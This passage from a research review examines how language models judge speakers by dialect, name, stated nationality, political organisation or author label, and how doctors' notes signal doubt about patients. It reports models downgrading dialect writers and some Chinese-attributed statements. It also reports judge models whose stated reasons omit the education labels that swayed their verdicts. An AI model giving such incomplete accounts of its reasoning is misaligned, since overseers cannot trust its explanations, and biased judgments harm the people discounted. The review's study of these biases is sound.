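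In the association task, the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait such as "uneducated" and five for its opposite, and assigned each to Writer A or Writer B. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model sorted every adjective by stereotype, and a score of 0 means its assignments showed no pattern in either direction.

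In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which of them should visit a career-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. A stereotypical choice counted as 1 and the opposite as −1. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 on the trait "uneducated" in this task and scored 1.0, the maximum, in the association task.

Nearly every combination of model and trait showed a significant bias. Germans also think of dialect speakers as friendly. The models usually followed that stereotype in their decisions, but more often reversed it when sorting adjectives. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family, including in all 22 significant decision-task comparisons that used dialect text. Bad spelling does not explain the results either. When the researchers garbled about half the words in the standard German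 texts, these produced less bias than the dialect texts on every trait except friendliness.

Some of these inferences are easier to defend than others. German dialect speakers are more likely to live outside cities, so a model that infers they live in rural areas may be relying on an accurate generalization, and where people live has little bearing on their credibility. Whether someone is "uneducated" does bear on their competence, and that inference is hard to justify when both writers have written the same encyclopedia article.

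A score near 1 shows that a model's choices were consistent, but not that it distinguished sharply between the writers. The model had to assign every adjective to one writer or the other, so even a slight but consistent leaning could produce a perfect score.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of comparison in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on six opposed pairs of traits, such as intelligence and stupidity, or articulation and incoherence. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated each tweet once on its own and once in the same prompt as the other tweet in its pair. The prompts asked about the content of the tweet, whereas Hofmann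 and colleagues had asked about the person who wrote it.

The main measure was Cohen's *d*. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the AAE tweet's rating from the SAE tweet's rating, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. If SAE tweets score 0.3 points higher for articulation on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5, *d* is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

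When the models rated each tweet on its own, SAE tweets scored higher on the good traits and lower on the bad ones. The gaps were widest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, with *d* for articulation between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. For determination, *d* was below 0.2. Most of LLaMA-3.1-8B's effects were below 0.5. When the models compared tweets side by side, the gaps grew for most traits in all three models. The change was largest in DeepSeek-V3, where *d* rose by 52% on average and every trait except determination showed a large effect. In other versions of LLaMA, comparison did not consistently widen the gaps.

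Opposite differences cancel out in *d*, so Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences. If half the pairs favored SAE by one point and half favored AAE by one point, *d* would be 0 but the average absolute difference would be one point. This measure also tended to rise in side-by-side ratings. It does not show which dialect a model disfavors, and random variation between ratings also increases it.

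The five-point scale probably explains part of the effect of comparison. A model with a slight preference for SAE may still give both versions of a tweet a 3 when it rates them separately. When it rates them together, dialect is the only difference between them, and the same slight preference can determine which gets the 4. The probabilities behind the ratings fit this explanation. Kondapally and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B could give two versions similar ratings for intelligence while assigning more probability to low ratings for the AAE version. They add that models tend to link opposed traits, so a small preference on one trait can spread to its opposite.

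Asking a model to compare speakers resembles its use in ranking job applicants, while asking about one speaker at a time resembles its use in answering individual users. Both methods are reasonable, but when effects are measured with different methods, researchers cannot attribute the difference between them to the models alone.

### Retests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest retest, an audit of 19 models run between January and March 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Social scientists increasingly use such models as annotators, to label large numbers of texts that people would otherwise have to read.

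One experiment varied only the first name in 211 short self-introductions. In one, the name is followed by "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The names were typical of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people in the United States. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, and Törnberg subtracted the rate of yes answers for white names from the rate for each other group.

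Most of these differences were tiny. Only 116 of 2,964 tests, or about 4%, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's result was significant. Törnberg puts weight on how often the models agree on the direction of a difference. That agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among 18 independent results would be, because the models learned from similar data and were given the same introductions.

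The models reversed the usual human bias in hiring. All 19 rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and the difference was significant in 12 models. All 19 also favored Black names, by 3.1 points on average, but the difference was not significant in any single model. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected because name-based hiring discrimination is well known and easy to test for.

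A second experiment used 15 self-introductions and 20 confrontational messages, each in an SAE and an AAE version, along with 16 questions. Some effects were very large.

| Question | Average difference, AAE minus SAE (percentage points) | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
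| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Attended university | −6 | 14 of 19 |

The models were far less likely to call the AAE writer an educated speaker, but their answers about whether the writer had been to university hardly changed. This suggests the largest effects concern manner of speech. A person who answers "no" to "professional tone" may be reporting what employers expect to hear, without thinking any less of the writer. Törnberg objects that AAE is a fully rule-governed variety and that nothing in its grammar justifies a penalty. Even so, the drop in intelligence ratings is better evidence of a low opinion of the person, and that drop is much smaller.

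Two design choices may have enlarged the effects. Each prompt contained ten texts in a random mixture of the dialects, so the models could compare them. The AAE versions were SAE texts with a list of grammatical features applied wherever they fit, so they may contain more of those features than people normally use.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which may change the results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama models. Those tests did not involve dialect. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared AAE with SAE and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini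 but increased it in Llama 3.2. None of these dialect studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models showed milder stereotypes when the prompt named a race than when it indicated race only through dialect. The two later studies reported more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it did not name it. Their prompts differed in more than one way.

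| Study | What the prompt named | Presentation | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race, with no text by the speaker | One at a time | Milder than dialect text |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect, in place of the text | Two writers together | Usually worse than dialect text |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect, in addition to the text | One at a time | Milder in two of three models |
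| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect, in addition to the text | Two tweets together | Worse in two of three models |

In the German study, naming the dialect produced more bias than using it in 70% of the significant comparisons in the association task and 88% in the decision task. Kondapally and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 showed less bias with the label than without it when rating tweets one at a time, although they conclude that naming a dialect intensifies bias across all models and traits. The evidence that naming a dialect increases bias comes mainly from prompts that compare two speakers, which Hofmann and colleagues never used.

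Developers have worked hard to train models not to make derogatory statements about racial groups. A prompt saying that someone "writes in Alemannic German dialect" is less likely to trigger that training, and Bui and colleagues point out that safety work has largely overlooked dialect. Unlike a racial label, a dialect label also describes how someone speaks or writes, so a model can treat it as information about the quality of the text.

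First names and dialect are both covert cues, which hint at a person's race without stating it. Yet in Törnberg's audit, the same 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, and AAE writers as much less hireable than SAE writers. Whether a prompt mentions a group explicitly or only hints at it therefore cannot fully explain the models' bias. Törnberg suggests that training has corrected bias against names but not bias against dialect, because human auditors notice bias against names more easily.

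The models may also respond to prestige, not only race. AAE differs from SAE in both, so comparing them cannot separate the two. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) added two varieties from Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin is a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on as broken English, while Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and formal settings. Using 260 sentences in all four varieties, they measured the probabilities that ten open-weight models gave to housing-related adjectives, such as "reliable" and "risky."

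All ten models associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Nigerian Standard English fared better than SAE when the prompt concerned screening tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer, from tenant to neighbor to roommate. Race or nationality alone would not explain why the two Nigerian varieties fared differently, nor would prestige alone explain why the standard variety lost its advantage for roommates. A language model generated the Nigerian sentences, and although two native speakers checked them, they may still reflect the model's version of Nigerian English more than the way Nigerians write.

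To settle the conflict, researchers would have to test the same models with a race label, a dialect label and the dialect itself, presenting speakers both one at a time and side by side. None of these studies did all of that.

### Hedged speech

Some researchers treat hedging, meaning phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps," as a covert cue to gender. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 job interview questions. Seven mostly small models scored the answers from 1 to 5 and then decided whether the candidate should advance. All seven scored the confident answers higher. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 against 3.28 for the confident ones, or about 20% lower. The paper's headline figure of 25.6% is roughly the same gap as a percentage of the hedged score. Llama-3.3-70B had the widest gap, with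 2.44 for hedged answers and 3.74 for confident ones.

This is weak evidence of prejudice against women. In the interview research that the paper cites, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, so a hedge reveals very little about the speaker's gender. Hedges also affect meaning. A person who says "I think the meeting is at noon" claims less than someone who says it is at noon, so a hearer is right to treat the first statement as less certain.

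Some of the paired answers also differ in content. When asked about managing several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to prioritize by urgency and impact and keep track of deadlines, while the confident candidate says they use task management tools. The scoring instructions reward good examples, so part of the gap may reflect what the candidates said. Kharchenko and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and considered them equivalent.

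The same paper tested answers that left out articles such as "the," as people often do in English when their first language has no articles. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals. Dropping an article rarely changes what a sentence claims, so this is a cleaner test than hedging, and its results were less uniform.

### Training models to give equal scores

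One remedy is to train a model to give the same score to two texts that say the same thing. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They took the score the model gave each SAE tweet on its own, then trained the model to give that score to both versions of the tweet. They chose the SAE scores because these were less negative, and they stress that they do not regard SAE as the norm.

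The training helped only partly. When the model rated tweets alone, the gap between dialects, measured by Cohen's *d*, shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction includes intelligence, but its detailed results show a wider gap for intelligence and list laziness, unsophistication and incoherence among the improvements. When the model rated tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The model had been trained on tweets shown one at a time, and what it learned did not carry over reliably to comparisons. Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than training, but the effects were less predictable.

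Kharchenko and colleagues trained models on pairs of hedged and confident answers, penalizing differences in both the scores and the models' internal representations of the answers. Across the five models they had the computing power to train, the average gap fell by 59%, from 0.55 to 0.23. It nearly disappeared in two of them and hardly changed in a third. They report a larger drop of 66%, from 0.67 to 0.23, because their starting average also includes two models they did not train.

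Equal scores are not enough, since a model can close the gap by rating everything alike. After such training, researchers also need to check that the model can still tell a good answer from a bad one. They should test whether it still recognizes real uncertainty in hedged statements too, because a model that has learned to ignore "I think" may give a guess as much weight as a firm statement.

### From a low opinion to disbelief

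Most of the traits in these studies that bear on credibility concern competence. "Unintelligent," "uneducated" and "incoherent" could all be reasons to doubt that a speaker knows something, unlike "rude," "loud" and "rural." Hardly any of the traits concern sincerity, which is the quality the jury doubted in Tom Robinson.

A hearer who judges a speaker to have low competence may still believe a particular claim the speaker makes. For example, someone may think a witness is uneducated but accept her word that the traffic light was red, because seeing a red light takes no education. The same prejudice could matter more if she were explaining a contract. Trait ratings cannot distinguish these cases because they describe the speaker or the style, not the truth of what the speaker said.

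Törnberg asked models whether a message was credible. The average difference of 14 percentage points against AAE is the most direct evidence here of a credibility deficit from dialect, though five of the 19 models did not share the pattern. The texts were self-introductions, which give a reader little reason for doubt, and a model could call one "not credible" because it sounds unprofessional. The first names had almost no effect on credibility judgments. None of the 76 combinations of model and ethnic group showed a significant difference in whether the person was judged credible. Only one showed a significant difference for the message, and it favored people with Asian names.

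*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measured trust directly, but varied speaking style instead of dialect. Models played a social-deduction game, in which players try to identify who has a secret role, and rated their trust in one another from 1 to 10. Some players spoke with a restricted linguistic range. Models acting as listeners could always tell these players from the others, but trust in them differed by no more than 0.03 points, and the other players' votes did not change significantly.

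## Whether the same claim is believed less from a different source

Some researchers keep a statement fixed and change only its stated source, which comes closer to testing whether a model believes a speaker. Their prompts explicitly state the source's nationality, organization, education or race, whereas dialect changes the text itself. Models responded strongly to some of these labels and hardly at all to others. However, most of these researchers did not ask the models how likely the statement was to be true.

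### Statements from "a person from China"

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models released between November 2024 and January 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty, arguing for the position it considered right. All four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 paragraphs from 0 to 1 and briefly explained each rating. They repeated this under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. Others attributed the paragraph to "a person," to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

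When no source was named, average agreement was above 0.9 for every pairing of writer and rater. Naming a person from China as the author lowered the average in all four models. Across all topics, the largest drop was 0.06, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the drop was 0.24 for DeepSeek, 0.14 for Grok 2, 0.05 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 0.03 for o3-mini. Because the ratings started near the top of the scale, a label could lower them far more than it could raise them.

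These averages include some complete reversals. DeepSeek gave a paragraph supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China." It explained that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China. The score for a defense of press freedom fell from 0.95 to 0.20 for similar reasons. The University of Zurich's news release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, puts DeepSeek's reduction at up to 75% on topics like Taiwan, much more than the average for international politics. Germani and Spitale saw no bias against Chinese sources on environmental topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed with Chinese sources slightly more than when the prompt gave no source.

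Other sources could have the same effect. Grok 2 scored a paragraph in favor of universal, publicly funded health care 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA," because the proposal did not match the American system. DeepSeek also lowered its score for a paragraph on Taiwan from 0.50 to 0 when the prompt named DeepSeek itself as the author.

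Germani and Spitale infer that the models expect people to share their government's position and rate statements against that expectation. They call this a procedural shortcut, not xenophobia. If they are right, the rating partly measures whether the statement is what its author would be expected to say, even though the prompt asked how much the model agreed with it. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, still calls the ratings the models' "own judgment of agreement."

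In either case, agreeing with a paragraph is different from believing its speaker. Most of the paragraphs recommend a policy, and a hearer can find a speaker knowledgeable and honest but still reject the policy. Nobody can say how often such recommendations are true, so the speaker's reliability is unknown and a credibility deficit can't be calculated from it. A rating of 0 could indicate disagreement with the position, or doubt that a Chinese person would hold it.

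The second possibility is closer to testimonial injustice than the phrase "procedural shortcut" suggests. DeepSeek's explanation relied on an assumption about what a Chinese person could think, much as the jury in Lee's novel assumed that Tom Robinson could not feel pity. The paragraph was evidence that this author disagreed with the Chinese government, but DeepSeek treated the disagreement as a fault in the paragraph. A model that did this regularly would harm Chinese dissidents most.

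### When an argument does not fit its source

Models may instead rate Chinese authors lower whatever they say. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need arguments on opposite sides of an issue, each presented under more than one source. Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) summarizes a preregistered experiment of this kind, *The Argument and the Letterhead*. Five chat models and one automated evaluator rated the strength of policy arguments from 0 to 1, each in a separate request. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organization, and College Republicans, a student group.

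| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The gap between the organizations depended on the argument, probably because a national-security argument seemed out of place coming from CODEPINK. A general preference for College Republicans would have produced the same gap for both arguments, and a better argument would have scored higher by the same amount under both names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed such effects on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o showed only small ones. The experiment had no condition without a source, so it cannot show whether one name lowered the score or the other raised it.

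Loi got the idea from an earlier, exploratory audit. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing 0.65. It lowered the rating to 0.60 when the source was Saskia Esken, co-chair of the center-left SPD, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's tradition. In another conversation, it rated an argument for reforming the limit 0.65, then raised the rating to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because support from such an unlikely source suggested a strong case. A mismatch between source and position therefore counted against one argument and for the other. Within each conversation, the model gave its ratings one after another, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

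Loi allows that models should sometimes consider who made a claim. If a reader can check a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof, the author's identity adds nothing. But models mostly read claims they cannot check, so it matters who is speaking, what they are in a position to know and what they stand to lose by saying it. When a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, the admission can deserve extra weight. For Loi, this holds only if the executive really said it, really stood to lose by saying it, and that potential loss gives some reason to think the statement reliable.

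Loi objects to conflating whether an argument is sound, whether its source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really made the argument. It is reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote a national-security argument, but that doubt does not show a flaw in the argument's reasoning.

Loi also warns that a model must base its expectations of what a source would normally say on the source's record and public commitments. Citing Fricker, Loi argues that a model that relies on stereotypes will keep discounting groups whose views people misrepresent. Esken's party has a long record on public spending, but little can be inferred about the politics of "a person from China" from nationality alone. Someone in China who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may also be taking a serious risk, which by Loi's reasoning would be a reason to trust their sincerity more.

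One might object that letting a model weigh what a speaker stands to lose by making a statement leaves more room for prejudice than forbidding it to consider sources at all. Loi replies that these potential losses vary too much between institutions and situations for anyone to write the rules in advance, and asks instead that models state their judgments about sources openly so that people can challenge them. This safeguard works only if a model's explanation mentions what influenced its rating, and Loi concedes that nobody can assume it does.

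### Author labels and unacknowledged influence

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often explanations mention such influences. They used six older models as judges, a common way of grading AI output. For each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, each judge chose the better text and gave a short reason. Each text came with a sentence describing its author, for example as educated or uneducated, and the researchers then swapped the descriptions.

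The paper's measure, the verdict shift, is the difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two arrangements. If the judge chose the first text in 70% of pairs when its author was described as "educated" and in 40% when its author was described as "uneducated," the shift is 30 percentage points. The paper also describes the measure as the share of verdicts that change, but the two can differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the subtraction.

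| Judge | Shift toward "educated" authors, stories (points) | Explanations mentioning education, stories | Explanations mentioning education, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Llama3-70B | 46 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices among stories depended heavily on the education label, but its explanations almost never mentioned the label. Age had a smaller effect. The judges tended to prefer texts by "old" authors, with a shift of 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories. No explanation of a choice between stories mentioned the author's age.

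Gender and ethnicity labels made little difference. Shifts for gender ranged from about 6 points toward women to 4 points toward men, and shifts for "Black" and "white" authors were also small and mixed. On the factual answers, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned ethnicity, although its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. For Gemma-3-27B, 25% of explanations mentioned it, and the verdicts did not shift. Explanations can therefore mention a label that had no measurable effect, as well as omit one that did.

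The results for ethnicity and gender do not rule out a small bias. Each set had 100 pairs, so a 5-point shift amounts to only five verdicts. The labels were also overt, and Hofmann and colleagues found milder stereotypes with overt racial cues than with dialect.

The education results are harder to defend as a sensible use of evidence. An educated author may be more likely to get facts right, so a judge that cannot check an answer has some reason to consider education. Education is much less relevant to whether a story is good, particularly when the judge can read the whole story. But the average shift across all the labels was larger for stories, at about 23 points, than for factual answers, at 18. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the standard of quality is vague. In both tasks the judges chose the better text, which is different from deciding whether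 a claim is true.

### Knowing a speaker's record and using it

A hearer who knows how often each of two speakers has been right needs labels less. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use that information. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. Of eight earlier reports that someone later checked, one source got seven right and the other got four. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which of the two answers it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed.

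| Model | Correctly named the better source | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could almost always tell which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not depend on the sources' records. Zhang and colleagues treat these questions as having no single correct answer. Still, if nothing else favors either answer, the source that was right four times out of eight is no better than chance, while the other source's answer is 87.5% likely to be correct. A sensible hearer would then always side with the better source, as GPT-6 Sol did.

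The way a prompt presented the record also affected how much models used it. Restating the relevant facts before the question raised the swap effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing those facts into a structured list made no clear further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point under every version of the prompt.

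Asking a model how reliable two speakers are is not enough to detect testimonial injustice, because it may rate them equally and still favor one in its decisions. Equal treatment can also be misleading, since a model that ignores everyone's record treats a careful witness no better than a careless one. The scenarios had no identity cues, so they cannot show whether models use one group's record less than another's.

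### A defendant's statement and simulated jurors

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) adds both the defendant's social background and something like testimony. It had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it, and each version appeared with and without a statement to the jury. The twelve jurors ranged from very conservative to very liberal. An expert scored the possible verdicts for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime.

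The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. On average it reduced severity in five models and increased it in the other fifteen. The largest average reduction was 0.55 points, in Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest increase was 0.59 points, in Qwen3.

Simulated jurors were also generally harsher toward defendants with backgrounds opposed to their own and more lenient toward those with similar ones. Wu found that this fit between juror and defendant mattered more than any other single factor, and connected it to studies of human juries.

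This does not establish a credibility deficit, because GPT-5.4 wrote each statement to suit the defendant's background, so the two defendants in a case made different statements. A verdict also depends on law and mercy as well as belief. In one case, a woman who stabbed her partner tells the jury that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. Believing every word might lead one juror to reduce the charge from murder to manslaughter, but might lead another, who had been inclined to acquit, to convict because she has admitted the stabbing.

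The role-playing also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model told to play a conservative juror from a small town may be predicting how such a person would vote. Its decisions could then accurately imitate human prejudice but be weak evidence of how much credibility the same model would give a witness when a user asks it directly.

### Harsher judgments of privileged speakers

In some tests, the group that usually has more social power fared worse. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models to write jokes in the voice of one kind of person about another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for wealthy speakers mocking poor targets than for the reverse. The models also refused more often for white speakers joking about Black people than for the reverse,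 with gaps ranging from 16 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 44 in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

A second experiment is closer to a judgment of credibility because the words stayed the same when the speaker changed. The models read that one person had told another a joke and judged the speaker's intention as malicious (scored 1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). The researchers then swapped the speaker and the listener. Even for jokes that mentioned no social group, the models judged white people joking to Black people as more malicious than the reverse, by 0.13 to 0.47 points on average. When the joke mocked a group to which neither person belonged, the difference was 0.46 to 0.80 points.

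The swap changes both the speaker and the listener, so it cannot show which of them affects the judgment. For refusals, Kim and colleagues partly separated the two by comparing each request with a version that named no speaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the request specified a straight speaker. Specifying a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average.

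Many people think a joke at the expense of a less powerful group is worse than one at the expense of a more powerful group, and that view could justify some of the difference in refusals. It is a much weaker reason to see malice in a joke that mentions no group. Kim and colleagues criticize the models both for treating privileged speakers as suspect and for treating marginalized ones as weak.

None of this is strictly testimonial injustice, since a joke is not a claim for the hearer to believe and a malicious person can be truthful. But a hearer who presumes bad intentions might also doubt a speaker's sincerity. The results are a reason to test for credibility deficits in every group, as Arnold and colleagues did in their urn game.

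### The experiment still needed

A direct test would add a track record to the urn game, which already has true and false claims, a stated probability for each claim, and an identity cue. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios include a track record but no identity cue.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, comes close to testing this. Its prompts include a log of how often two people, Oren and Teo, were right over twenty weeks. The model has to report both totals and choose which person it would ask. Other questions concern claims such as "God answers prayer." These could not be used to calculate a credibility deficit, because people have no agreed way to establish whether they are true. But researchers could adapt the log for this purpose by adding identity cues and using claims with known answers.

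Suppose a model must judge whether a delivery has reached a village, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A resident says that it has. A log shows that she was right in 16 of 20 earlier weeks, and the researchers keep her accuracy at 80% in the test. The model also sees a reading from a sensor that it knows is 70% accurate. If the resident's errors and the sensor's are independent, Bayes' rule gives her claim a probability of 90% when the sensor reading supports it and 63% when it does not. The sensor gives the model some basis for distinguishing her true claims from her false ones, and the researchers would report results for the two separately.

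The researchers would then change only the cue to the resident's group, and repeat the test with a record of 10 out of 20 and with no log. If a gap between groups appears without a log and disappears when both speakers have the same good record, the model is using a stereotype only where it lacks better information. If the gap remains, the model is still using the stereotype despite evidence against it, which McWilliams, following Fricker, treats as the mark of prejudice. The model might also give less weight to one group's record. For example, improving the record from 10 to 16 might raise its credence in one group's claims by 0.30 and in the other's by only 0.15.

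Researchers should ask the model to count a speaker's successes and to judge her claim in separate conversations. Asking for the count just before the judgment would restate her record, and restating the facts greatly increased the record's influence on Qwen3.5-27B. Zhang and colleagues also found that this model never recognized two equal records as equal in their main scenarios, although it nearly always ranked unequal ones correctly. If a model names one of two equal sources as better, an identity cue could determine which one it names, so researchers should present speakers one at a time as well as together.

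The claims should also concern matters where group membership has no bearing on a source's credibility, such as a delivery to a village. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models prefer when sources conflict, notes that marginalized individuals can be more credible than institutions on matters involving race or gender. For example, a woman's report of how her employer treats women may deserve more belief than the company's account.

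The test does not need to be very large. If the differences within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 125 pairs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05 at the 5% significance level.

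## How patients' accounts are received

Researchers have measured doubt about patients' testimony in both doctors and language models. Doctors depend heavily on testimony because no instrument can measure a patient's pain or confirm that she took her pills every morning. A doctor who doubts her may order fewer tests or prescribe weaker drugs. Because researchers cannot check these reports either, they rarely know how reliable a patient is and so cannot compute a credibility deficit. They instead compare responses to different patients, or to the same patient described in different words.

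### Words of doubt in medical notes

A doctor's notes can indicate whether the doctor believed the patient. "She has a headache" presents the headache as a fact, "she says she has a headache" leaves the matter open, and "she claims she has a headache" suggests doubt. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Beach and others that looked for such cues in notes from an internal medicine clinic. The researchers searched for quotation marks around a patient's words, as when a patient states that his pain is "still a 10." They also searched for evidentials, which are words such as "says" and "complains" that mark a statement as someone's report, and for words of judgment such as "claims" and "insists." All of these were more common in notes about Black patients than white patients.

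Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, extended the method to combinations of race and gender, since a Black woman may face doubts that Black men and white women do not. They stopped counting quotation marks and added negative words, such as "combative," and stigmatizing ones, such as "faking." They searched the notes of about 33,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They counted a patient as wronged if one kind of word appeared in that patient's notes at more than a tenth of the highest rate for any patient, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

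When the researchers compared races or genders separately, no difference broke their fairness rule. When they compared the eight combinations of race and gender in pairs, for each of the four kinds of word, 110 of 112 comparisons broke a second rule. They conclude that the injustice shows only when race and gender are considered together. But the second rule is far stricter, allowing a difference of only about 1%, while the first lets one group's rate fall to 80% of the other's. If 50% of one group and 47% of another exceeded the cutoff, the pair would pass the first rule and fail the second, whether or not race and gender had any combined effect. The paper reports no significance tests. On the full data, white patients are the worst treated under the second rule.

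A follow-up, *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2026), added age and used an algorithm that infers possible causes from patterns of correlation. The algorithm linked race and age directly to words of judgment, and linked gender to every other kind of word. However, the study also added five synonyms for each word on the list. The longer list produced 9.4 million matches in the notes of about 42,000 patients, or more than 220 per patient, so it probably picked up a lot of ordinary medical prose.

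### The objection from routine usage

Even the shorter lists contain words that doctors use routinely. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, searched 54,936 hospital admission notes by 1,249 clinicians for 13 words and phrases, most of them evidentials. At least one appeared in 71% of the notes. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42%, while "claims" appeared in only 0.3%.

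After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several other factors, the odds that a note contained one of these expressions were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 70% of white patients' notes contained such an expression, the figure for comparable Black patients would be about 74%. The 2021 clinic study found a similar ratio, 1.25. Lee and colleagues also tested whether race and sex had a combined effect, and found none.

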